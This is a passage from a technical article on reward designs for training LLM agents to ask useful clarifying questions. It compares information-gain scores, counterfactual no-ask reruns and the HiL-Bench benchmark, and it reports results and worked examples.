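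Another check used τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. Actions labelled "good" had a mean score of 0.380 and a median of 0.247, compared with 0.017 and 0.012 for those labelled "meaningless". A tool call counted as good if it was executable, appropriate and not a repeat, and a message counted as good if it was neither empty nor a repeat. The meaningless actions included invalid or repeated tool calls, empty messages, repeated clarifying questions and ending the conversation too early. Failed lookups that still revealed something, such as that an order was not in the database, went into a separate category. The labels were not used in training.

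By these definitions, "good" means well-formed and new, so asking whether the trip was for work would count as good the first time the agent did it. Some of the meaningless actions were also almost certain to score low. When an agent repeats a question, for example, the user's earlier answer stays in the context after InfoPO masks the later one. The check therefore shows that the score separates working steps from broken or redundant ones, but not that it separates useful questions from useless ones. A comparison of question types comes closer to testing usefulness. Questions about a specific missing detail averaged 0.36 and openers such as "Could you tell me more?" averaged 0.20, although the order reversed when the score had a fixed weight in training.

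Kong and colleagues also compared InfoPO with three other reinforcement-learning methods. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Untrained | Best of the three other methods | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (UserGym) | 0.441 | 0.565 | 0.588 |
| Guessing a hidden entity (UserGym) | 0.292 | 0.424 | 0.488 |
| Persuasion (UserGym) | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.535 |
| Programming, share of tests passed (ColBench) | 0.242 | 0.457 | 0.534 |
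| Telecom customer service (τ²-Bench) | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.188 |

Another method did better than InfoPO on only one of the eight UserGym tasks, persuasion. The gain on the programming benchmark is substantial, bringing this small model level with GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, which passed 0.529 of the tests. The gains in customer service are tiny. τ²-Bench has only 178 tasks, so the lead in telecom is about one task at most. Averaged over all 13 measures, InfoPO scored 0.455 and the best other method 0.410. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the averages were 0.481 and 0.416.

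So the score can help an agent learn. It could help even if it is inaccurate about individual questions, because a rough signal is better than none when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. But it can't replace the task reward, since an agent trained on the score alone averaged 0.312.

### When a changed action doesn't make the question worthwhile

Jaques and colleagues accept that one agent may influence another in unhelpful ways but argue that messages are safer than other actions. The listener can ignore a message, and its own reward comes only from the game, so it should learn to react only to messages that help. If a language-model agent were equally selective, a change in its next action would be decent evidence that the reply was useful.

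But agents often trust bad information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive faithful tool results, misleading results or no results, within the same task procedure. Misleading results could leave an agent worse off than no results, especially when they kept it on the wrong path and prevented it from recovering. A user's mistake can have the same effect. In the Boston example, the question still scores 1.61 when the user says "Tuesday" by mistake. Eccles and colleagues likewise observed that most ways of making a listener's actions depend on messages are actively unhelpful, and they used the influence term only to get agents to start using the channel.

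The score also doesn't account for the stakes. If the agent's prior probabilities match the odds, the aisle-or-window question again scores higher than the airport question, even though the airport question is worth twenty times as much.

The score also doesn't distinguish a change of plan from a change of wording. Suppose the agent asks what the trip is for, the user mentions a wedding, and the agent replies "How lovely, a wedding!" before booking the flight it would have booked anyway. If the user's reply raised the probability of the word "wedding" from 0.001 to 0.5, that word adds 6.2 nats to the score, almost four times as much as correcting the flight. A researcher could reduce this problem by scoring only the parts of a tool call that affect the outcome, such as the date and the airport. The score may also credit a question for information the user volunteered. If the agent asks whether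 the trip is for work and the user replies "Yes, and I have to be there on Tuesday", the question about work gets credit for the change of day.

Action advising, a much older line of research, considered correctness and stakes as well as whether the action would change. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained agent taught a beginner to play video games using a limited number of hints. A hint is wasted if the student was already going to make the right move. In the paper's "mistake correcting" method, the student announces its intended move, and the teacher gives a hint only if it would choose a different move and the situation is important enough. The teacher measures importance as the gap between the expected rewards of the best and worst moves. In Pac-Man, with a budget of 1,000 hints, students taught this way consistently learned faster than students whose teacher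 considered importance alone.

Torrey and Taylor could safely treat hints that confirmed the student's intended move as wasted, because their teacher knew both that move and the right one before giving a hint. An agent that asks a user learns only after asking whether the answer confirms what it already intended to do.

### When a worthwhile question leaves the next action unchanged

A low score is also ambiguous, most simply when the answer confirms the agent's plan. The agent that was already 99% likely to choose Monday scores 0.01 when told Monday is right, even though the question was well worth asking on average.

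The agent may also fail to take in a useful answer. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The researchers probed the agent's beliefs at each stage and found that it typically formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as it had acted, then kept that belief after the feedback contradicted it. If an agent ignores a user's reply in this way, the question's score will be near zero. Huang and colleagues give an example in which two agents receive the same decisive answer. One follows it and earns a reward of 1, while the other ignores it and still has an expected reward of 1/2. A low score is correct for the second agent because it gained nothing from the answer. But if training then discourages the question, that agent will get fewer chances to learn to use the answer.

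Finally, an answer can matter several actions later. An agent might ask for the user's budget, search for all flights to Boston, and then choose one. The search command is the same whatever the budget is, so the question scores about zero, even though the budget determines which ticket the agent buys. The same problem arises when an agent needs both a day and a time but asks for them separately. After learning the day, it asks for the time, whatever the day is.

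Eccles and colleagues account for delayed effects by measuring how all the earlier messages together affect each action. A researcher could adapt this by masking the user's reply and scoring every later action in the rollout. But language-model agents repeat information from the reply in their own later text. If the agent wrote "Searching for flights under $300" before choosing a ticket, masking the user's reply leaves the budget in the context, so the final choice remains likely. Masking that sentence as well would remove anything else the agent worked out in it.

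## Did the answer bring the agent closer to the correct result?

If a user means Monday but says "Tuesday" by mistake, InfoPO gives the question a high score, because the reply changed the booking. A developer who knows the right ticket can avoid this by scoring that ticket instead of the agent's action. Li and colleagues do so in CIGAsk, their training method. After each question, they compute

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}\setminus u_t)$$

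Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_{\le t}$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply, and $u_t$ is the reply. The second term uses the same conversation with the reply blanked out and the question left in. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer. The score is positive if the reply raised this probability and negative if the reply lowered it.

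Suppose the reference model gives the correct Monday flight a probability of 0.8 without a reply, and the mistaken reply "Tuesday" lowers this to 0.02. The score is ln(0.02/0.8), or −3.7 nats, whereas InfoPO gave the same exchange +1.61. Small talk about a wedding doesn't affect the score, because the correct answer doesn't contain any. The score can also reward a reply that only matters later. If four flights are equally likely, learning the day raises the probability of the right one from 0.25 to 0.5 and scores 0.69 nats, even though the agent would ask for the time next whatever the day.

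A test that doesn't use the correct answer can't distinguish helpful replies from harmful ones in this way. *BALAR* (2026) describes a reward for medical questions that has a frozen model estimate the probability of each possible answer before and after the patient's reply. The reward is the fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are, divided by the maximum possible entropy. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options have 0.2 each. If a confused reply raises one wrong option to 0.94 and lowers the other three options, including the correct one, to 0.02 each, the reward is 0.75 out of 1, while Li and colleagues' formula gives −3.0.

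Li and colleagues clip each score to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, then multiply it by 0.3. The upper limit happens to correct a problem in the Boston example. The agent that was 99% sure of Monday had less to gain from asking than the one that was 80% sure, but got a higher average score. Clipping reduces its average from 0.93 to 0.41, below the other agent's 0.50. The lower limit is less helpful because it can make a negative average positive. A question whose reply gains 2 nats one time in four and loses 2 nats the other three times averages −1 nat before clipping and +0.125 after.

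The method then standardises the scores across all the questions in a rollout group, so the factor of 0.3 largely cancels out. A question gets credit from this part of the training signal only if it scores above the group's average. Rollouts without questions aren't compared, so the agent can learn from the score what to ask but not whether to ask. To teach it when to ask, Li and colleagues add a separate bonus or penalty of 0.3, based on the dataset's labels for which of its questions are ambiguous.

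### A vague question and a targeted one

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table of a company's deferred tax assets in 2018 and 2019. The user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and means the amount at the end of 2019, which is 73,260.

An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user replies that the question is about the operating loss carryforward, which the model already knew. The model then answers 131,028, which wrongly combines the two years. The trained model asks, "Which period are you asking about?", learns that the user means December 31, 2019, and gives the right amount.

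If the reference model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4 before either reply, the first reply probably leaves it there and scores about zero. If the date raises it to 0.9, the second scores 0.81 nats. (These probabilities are only illustrative.)

The vague question scores badly partly because the simulator's instructions tell GPT-4o to answer only the one point the agent asks about, never reveal figures from the table, and push back when a question is vague. The ban on figures is essential because almost any question would score well if the simulated user revealed "73,260" in reply. But a real person asked for more context might well have mentioned the year.

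### How well CIGAsk worked

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 1,300 example conversations, then ran up to 300 steps of reinforcement learning, allowing up to three questions per rollout. They repeated the training for each of three datasets. PACIFIC contains questions about financial tables, AbgCoQA has conversations about a passage of text, and AmbigNQ has general-knowledge questions, 79% of them ambiguous. The score is word overlap with the correct answer for PACIFIC and AbgCoQA, and exact match for AmbigNQ.

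| Model | PACIFIC | PACIFIC, when the model asked | AbgCoQA | AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B, free to ask | 0.481 | 0.418 | 0.554 | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 0.543 | never asked | 0.589 | 0.056 |
| Fine-tuned 7B | 0.581 | never asked | 0.638 | 0.109 |
| CIGAsk 3B | 0.673 | 0.633 | 0.635 | 0.271 |
| CIGAsk 7B | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.724 | 0.511 |

The gains are large, especially on AmbigNQ, and the 7B model learned to ask far more often about ambiguous questions than clear ones. But the information-gain score accounts for only part of this. A 7B model trained without it, using the task reward and the ambiguity bonus, still reached 0.744 on PACIFIC.

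All these results come from a single random seed. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.581 to 0.795, but it could explain much of the gap between 0.744 and 0.795. CIGAsk also did well with two other small models, scoring 0.774 on PACIFIC with Gemma-2-9B and 0.709 with Zephyr-7B. The reported scores for rival methods with the same models were 0.726 and 0.681, though under different evaluation procedures.

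### IGPO and search agents

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, had already used the probability of the correct answer to train agents that search the web. Their method, IGPO, pauses after each search and appends a fixed sentence to the effect that the agent now knows enough to answer, followed by the correct answer. It then computes

$$p_t = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_t, a_{<j})\Big), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

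where $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the correct answer, $h_t$ is everything up to the end of turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reward $r_t$ is the rise in the answer's typical probability per token since the previous turn. IGPO doesn't mask anything, so a turn also gets credit for what the agent worked out while choosing its search terms.

IGPO subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, which brings the score closer to the value of information. In the Boston example, a confirmation raises the probability of the right flight from 0.8 to 1 and scores 0.2, while a correction scores 0.8. The average, 0.32, is exactly how much the reply improves the reward of an agent that picks flights with those probabilities. For the agent that was 99% set on Monday, the average is 0.21, which also equals the gain. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Likelihood-Based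 Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the probability of a reference answer equals the expected success rate of a model that samples its answer and must match the reference exactly. This holds for IGPO only if the answer is a single token, because IGPO averages over the tokens of longer answers.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on seven question-answering datasets. It scored 58.7 out of 100 for word overlap, compared with 51.9 after ordinary GRPO. A 3B model improved from 32.3 to 47.6.

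An independent comparison was much less favourable to IGPO. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained several models with IGPO and with the task reward alone, and measured how often their answers exactly matched the correct ones.

| Model and format for search commands | Task reward alone | IGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, XML-style | 42.4% | 42.9% |
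| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML-style | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML-style | 45.5% | 29.7% |

IGPO roughly matched the simpler method with Qwen3-8B and did worse with the Qwen2.5 model that Wang and colleagues had used. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the probabilities are too noisy in a model that is weak at following instructions and using its context. Their set-up also differed in that the agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the web and could search at most four times, and they describe their version of IGPO as using log-probabilities. Because IGPO worked in one set-up and lost 11 points in another, it needs testing again before anyone relies on it for a new task.

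### Scoring the user's goal

Many tasks have no short correct answer, but the developer may still know what the simulated user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses this knowledge to train a small separate model, the clarifier, which works alongside an agent on τ-Bench's customer-service tasks. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier either asks the user a question or does nothing.

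The clarifier receives what the paper calls the Information Gain Reward. Its own model computes the average log-probability per token of a plain-language statement of the user's goal, first without the question and reply in context and then with both. The reward is the change between the two values. Like IGPO, this method uses the model being trained to compute the reward.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for a larger grey leather pair and pay with a gift card. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the grey pair, the customer confirms what the conversation had already established. The average log-probability of the goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, giving a reward of −0.05. If the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer gives the gift card's ID, and the average rises to −2.62, giving a reward of 0.65. Asking nothing earns 0,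 so the clarifier scores higher by staying silent than by asking a redundant question.

Some of that 0.65 probably comes from how hard the ID is to guess. The goal statement contains the full ID, so the model can copy it token by token once the customer has typed it. An answer such as "no, keep the old pair" might affect the outcome more but change the probability of only a few words. Other measures of information gain about what the user wants have the same weakness, including the one that ranked the seat question above the airport question.

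In the paper, the clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, was trained on retail tasks alongside one agent and then tested with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Agent | Success without clarifier | Success with clarifier | Change in total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 17.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 21.2% | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 40.0% | +4.2 |
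| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.7% | +0.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 16.5% | +0.6 |

The paper reports an average gain in success rate of 3.7 percentage points with 0.3 extra steps, although the success rates in the table average out to a gain of 3.4 points. These figures give the retail and airline groups equal weight. Weighting each task equally lowers the gain to about 2.6 points, because there are fewer airline tasks and they improved more. All five agents improved, which suggests that the clarifier's questions also help agents it didn't train with.

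Knowing the goal doesn't guarantee success. When the user told the Qwen3-8B agent everything at the start, it still completed only 18% of the tasks, a gain of less than 3 points. The timing of the question also matters. In one airline task, the user wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The clarifier asked which only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The reply could still make the goal statement more likely, but it came too late to affect the purchase.

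### When many results are acceptable

A correct answer such as 73,260 is easier to score than a computer program because it is short and no other answer is right, while a program is long and many different programs can do the same job.

Answer length alone is a manageable problem, because the reward can use log-probability instead of raw probability. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is less than one in a billion, and changes in it are too small to be useful. The log-probability is about −21, and changes in it are still noticeable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewards based on raw probabilities failed on long answers, while those based on log-probabilities still worked. On long answers, however, log-probability rewards did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

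Tasks with more than one correct result are harder to score. Suppose the user would accept either of two flights, but the dataset lists only one as correct. Before the user's reply, the model gives the listed flight a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.3. After the reply, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The reply scores −1.6 nats because the listed flight has become less likely, even though the chance of an acceptable booking has risen from 0.8 to 1. A developer can fix this by adding up the probabilities of both flights, but a programming task usually has too many correct programs to list.

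One substitute is the goal statement from the τ-Bench experiment, which stays the same however the agent achieves the goal. Another is to have the agent produce a result before and after the reply and grade both. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) does this for search by generating an answer from the evidence available after each turn and rewarding the change in the answer's score. A programming agent could write its code with and without the user's reply, and the question's score would be the difference in the share of tests passed. This gives credit to any program that works, but the agent has to write two programs for each question. In a long customer-service task, the agent could have to attempt most of the task twice.

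Developers can also measure in advance which kinds of information matter. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real software bug reports and had an agent try to fix the bugs. Its success rate was 23.7% on 700 altered reports, compared with 43.8% when nothing was missing. They trained a model to predict success from which kinds of detail were present. They then estimated how much each kind contributed using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Error messages had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098) and then the software's version and environment. The expected behaviour contributed less (0.057). The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the order is only a rough guide.

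Vijayvargiya and colleagues used this ranking, and whether a user could plausibly answer, to reward an 8-billion-parameter question-asking model. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking 3.0 questions per bug instead of 5.1. That is a good result for a reward that doesn't use a correct program. But the ranking is an average over many bugs, so a question about an error message gets the same credit for its topic even when that message is useless.

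*When and What to Ask* (2026) scores questions against a checklist of what is missing from each request. A question earns 0.8 if it covers at least one item, or 1.0 if it covers them all. A question that covers none loses 0.8, and a premature answer loses 2.0. This works even if there are many acceptable results, but someone has to write a checklist for every task, and every item counts equally regardless of its effect on the outcome.

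### Why a higher probability doesn't show that the reply was necessary

If the reference model gives the right flight a probability of 0.6 without the reply and 0.95 with it, the question scores 0.46 nats. But an agent that always books the most likely flight would have booked the right one anyway, so the reply's realised value was zero before subtracting the penalty for asking.

Like any masked-answer comparison, the score also leaves out what the agent might have done instead of asking, such as checking the user's calendar. The frozen model also isn't updated as the agent learns. After a few hundred training steps on financial tables, an agent might learn that users who don't mention a year usually mean the latest one. It could then answer 73,260 without asking, but the frozen model would still give "Which period?" a high score.

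Agents often succeed without the information they seem to need. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard copy of Wikipedia used to train search agents lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained on the task reward alone still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once during training, including 831 for which every attempt in the rollout group was right. Zhao and colleagues think the agent often remembered or guessed the answers. An agent is less likely to remember a particular user's travel plans, but it can still guess them. The Boston agent guesses correctly four times in five.

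A high score doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed with the reply either. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, adds up a related information-gain score over each rollout. The total averaged 4.06 in rollouts that ended with a correct answer and 2.10 in those that ended with a wrong one. According to the paper, however, the higher totals may simply reflect easier questions.

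*TreeHCA* (2026) treats the change in the correct answer's log-probability as only a convenient substitute for the change in the chance of success. When a turn scores negative, the method returns to the point before it and has the agent try alternatives. A developer looking for unnecessary questions would also have to try alternatives to turns that score positive, since those contain the questions that appear to have helped.

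## Would the agent have succeeded without asking?

The most direct test is a no-ask rerun. A developer saves the state of the task just before the agent asked, then has the agent finish from there several times, letting it ask and get a reply in some runs and blocking the question in the others. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much asking helped, before accounting for its downsides.

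*Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns like this to train an agent to decide when to consult a memory of its earlier tasks. Whenever the agent consults the memory during a rollout, the method repeats the earlier steps, blocks the lookup for that turn and lets the agent continue. The agent receives a fixed bonus for the lookup if the original rollout did better than the rerun, and an equal penalty if it did worse, counting both the reward and the number of steps. On SciWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, an agent trained with this bonus completed 70.5% of tasks in an average of 17 rounds, compared with 65.0% in 27 rounds without the bonus.

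This bonus has the same flaw as labelling each question by whether its answer changed the booking. When the Boston user confirms the default flight, both rollouts book the right ticket but the one with the question is longer, so a worthwhile question gets the penalty four times in five. Averaging the differences in reward and then subtracting a penalty for asking avoids this.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared asking with other actions at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent uses software tools. They copied the environment at each point and made the agent spend one turn asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one, where the task allowed it. The agent then continued freely. They scored each continuation by its success, minus penalties for the interaction and for unauthorised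 irreversible actions. Always asking scored 0.165 below the best fixed choice of action, while always searching scored only 0.007 below it. But the agent was forced to ask, including many questions it would never have asked otherwise, so the result is weak evidence about the questions it chooses to ask.

### Returning to the moment before the question

Both sets of continuations have to start from the same state. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) defines that state as the environment, the history visible to the agent and the number of steps it has left. If the user is simulated, the developer also has to restore the user's hidden goal and what the user has already said. Copying the conversation doesn't restore changes the agent has made to the environment, such as editing a file or reserving a seat.

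Cai and colleagues restore the state by restarting and replaying the recorded actions, which works only if the same actions always have the same results. They note that this holds in their simulators but may fail where events are random or irreversible. For example, a developer can't undo an email that an agent has sent to a real airline.

The exact starting point matters too, because many agents reason privately before they act. If the saved text includes "I should ask which day she wants to leave", the agent already knows what is missing and may go straight to the calendar. Starting before that reasoning removes the hint, but the agent then has to reason again in each continuation, so the developer should allow that reasoning in both arms.

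### Which later questions to block

An agent that can't ask on one turn may ask on the next. If the developer blocks only one turn, as Cai and colleagues do with memory lookups, the comparison may measure little more than the effect of a short delay. Blocking every later question as well measures the combined value of this question and any the agent would have asked afterward. A compromise is to block only questions on the same subject, though another model then has to judge which ones those are.

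The choice can change the result. In the earlier example, four flights are equally likely, morning and evening on Monday and Tuesday, and a flexible ticket always gives 0.6. An agent that asks for both the day and the time books the right flight and gets 1, ignoring the cost of asking. If the developer blocks only the question about the day, two flights remain possible and the agent does best to buy the flexible ticket, so that question seems to be worth 0.4. The same is true of the question about the time. But blocking both questions also leaves the agent with 0.6, so together they are worth 0.4, not 0.8.

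Questions with overlapping answers cause the opposite error. If "Which day?" and "When is your meeting?" would both reveal the day, blocking only one of them makes no difference, but blocking both does.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues found that the results of rerunning single decisions can also mislead when they are used to guide many decisions in a row. They trained a separate controller on their rerun results to choose the kind of action for an agent based on Qwen3-8B. The agent's score fell by 0.071 when the controller intervened on about 93% of turns, but rose by 0.034 when the controller handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row. Each training example had shown one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the controller had no data on the effects of repeated interventions.

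### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose asking raises the agent's success rate at one point in a task from 0.6 to 0.8. With $n$ continuations in each arm, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4}{n}}$$

With eight continuations per arm, the standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the effect, so the developer could easily conclude that a useful question did harm. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 160 continuations per arm, or 320 per question, which is far too many to run for every question in training.

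Measuring the average benefit across many questions takes much less compute. The developer can sample 160 questions from different rollouts, run one no-ask continuation for each, and compare the results with the recorded outcomes. If the success rates are again 0.8 and 0.6, the standard error of the average benefit is about 0.05. It will often be somewhat smaller, because tasks that are easy with the question tend to be easy without it.

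The individual results are still almost useless for judging individual questions. If each of the 160 questions raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, the questions would still appear to differ because of chance. About 51 would appear to have turned a failure into a success, about 19 would appear to have turned a success into a failure, and the other 90 would appear to have made no difference.

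The developer should randomly choose which rollouts to rerun. If they rerun only successful ones, the success rate in the asking arm is automatically 1, and with these figures the apparent benefit of asking doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) addresses the general problem of comparing decisions when researchers have run only some of the alternatives.

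Sampling many bookings with different users also makes it possible to estimate the average benefit of asking, which is 0.2 before subtracting the penalty for asking. Rerunning one question can't provide this estimate, because the user's hidden goal is part of the saved state. The Boston user either confirms the default in every rerun or corrects it in every rerun.

Making the model choose its most probable token every time doesn't remove the noise either. Liu, Jiao and colleagues used that setting and ran one continuation per action. When they repeated the labelling three times, the action labelled best changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the runs had in common. Some changes may have been between actions with nearly equal scores, but labels that change at almost half of the decision points are unreliable for judging a single decision.

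A finer measure than success or failure can help. To train an 8-billion-parameter model to choose search queries, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, returned to one point in a run, tried eight alternative queries and continued the run to the end from each. They ranked the queries first by whether the agent answered the task correctly, but this decided only 6% of the training comparisons. For the rest, they used how quickly the agent found the evidence it needed. After the same number of queries, the trained model had found 89.5% of the required evidence on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several lookups, compared with 78.3% for the untrained model. However, this method only ranks queries against each other, so they relied on the datasets' lists of required evidence to decide when the agent should stop.

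### Comparing rollouts that asked with rollouts that didn't

Training already produces several rollouts of each task, and the agent often asks in some and not in others. Comparing the average rewards of these two groups requires no extra rollouts.

The comparison is fair when the rollouts were identical up to the choice. On the first turn, every rollout in a group has the same request and the same hidden goal, and chance determines whether the agent asks. The difference in average reward is then an unbiased estimate of what opening with a question adds over opening with another action. Private reasoning complicates this somewhat, because in rollouts where the agent reads the request more carefully, it may be both more likely to ask and more likely to get the airport right. The question would then get credit for the careful reading.

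A single group is too small to show much. If two of five rollouts asked, and the success rates are again 0.8 and 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.4. The developer has to average over many groups, and the average covers only tasks on which the agent asks in some rollouts but not in others.

Later in the task, the comparison is usually biased because the rollouts have already diverged. In some rollouts, the agent might open the calendar, find the date and succeed 90% of the time without asking. In others, it might skip the calendar, ask for the date and succeed 70% of the time, but it would have succeeded only 50% of the time without the reply. Comparing the 90% and 70% success rates makes asking appear to lower success by 20 percentage points, although asking raised success by 20 points in the rollouts where the agent asked.

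A group of five rollouts offers no comparison if all of them asked or none did. This happens in about 6% of groups when the agent asks half the time, 59% when it asks 90% of the time, and 95% when it asks 99% of the time. Search agents can reach such high rates quickly. *SAAS* (2026) describes an agent trained only on whether its final answer was right, which by step 50 of training almost never attempted a question without searching. A developer could no longer learn from the rollout groups whether all those searches were necessary.

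*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes SAAS, a method that compares rollouts in which the agent can search with rollouts in which it can't. A developer could do the same with questions by disabling them from the start in two of every five rollouts, chosen at random. Each group of rollouts then allows a fair comparison, provided the agent still tries its best when it can't ask. The comparison measures the value of being able to ask at all, but it can't separate a good question from a useless one in the same rollout.

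When an agent never asks, a developer can instead insert a question. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inserts actions in this way to teach models to use tools such as a calculator. The method picks a point in a finished rollout where the model gave a relatively high probability to the word "calculate". It keeps the text up to there, forces the model to open the calculator, and lets it continue. If every original rollout in the group failed, training uses the difference in reward between the new rollout and the old one. Otherwise it uses the ordinary comparison of rewards within the group. The same procedure could insert a question to the user where the model came close to asking one. But it relies on the inserted rollouts only when all the originals have failed, so it is suited to finding missed opportunities to ask and can't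 identify unnecessary questions.

### Checking the tasks before training

A developer can avoid some of these comparisons by choosing tasks that the agent can't complete without help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators took tasks from existing benchmarks and introduced three to five "blockers" into each, meaning information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The annotators rejected anything an experienced developer could guess, such as a common default port number.

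Every task then had to pass two checks. The reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time without help, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. The second check excludes tasks that are too hard even with that information, since they would also pass the first.

A developer running the first check on new tasks needs more than a few attempts at each, because an agent with a 60% success rate fails three times in a row about 6% of the time.

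The agent in HiL-Bench can put questions to a simulated human. A language model checks whether a question targets one of the blockers and, if so, returns the missing information. Otherwise the reply is "irrelevant question". This makes it easy to calculate two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

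$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, each uncovering a different one of five blockers, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 14.5%.

The table shows how often four models succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to decide whether to ask.

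| Model | SQL, all information | SQL, may ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, all information | Software, may ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

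The gap is large, partly because missing a single blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the SQL blockers. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers independently would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Many blockers are also discovered only once the agent starts working. When Trinh and colleagues gave the same model the SQL task descriptions but no access to the database, its questions covered only 11% of the blockers.

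Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3. The leaderboard scores are unlabeled but are probably success rates, since GPT-5.4 has 9.7 there and a combined success rate of 9% in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. On the leaderboard, though, the top two models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

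Smaller models can learn some of this through reinforcement learning. The *HiL-Bench* training experiment used Qwen3-32B, an open model, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Task success was not part of the reward.

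| Test domain | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after training on the other domain | Ask-F1 after training on the same domain | Success before | Success after training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model's asking clearly improved, but it succeeded on only about four more of the 30 test tasks in SQL and two more of the 30 in software. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a company article about the experiment, concludes from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. But the model may have learned something simpler, such as to ask more often. Measuring how often it asks on fully specified tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but every task in the benchmark has something missing.

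The two checks make HiL-Bench convenient for training because a question can earn credit without a rerun. But they apply to whole tasks, so while the developer knows that the agent can't succeed with no help, they have to rely on the annotators' judgement that each blocker is essential.

### What the agent already knows

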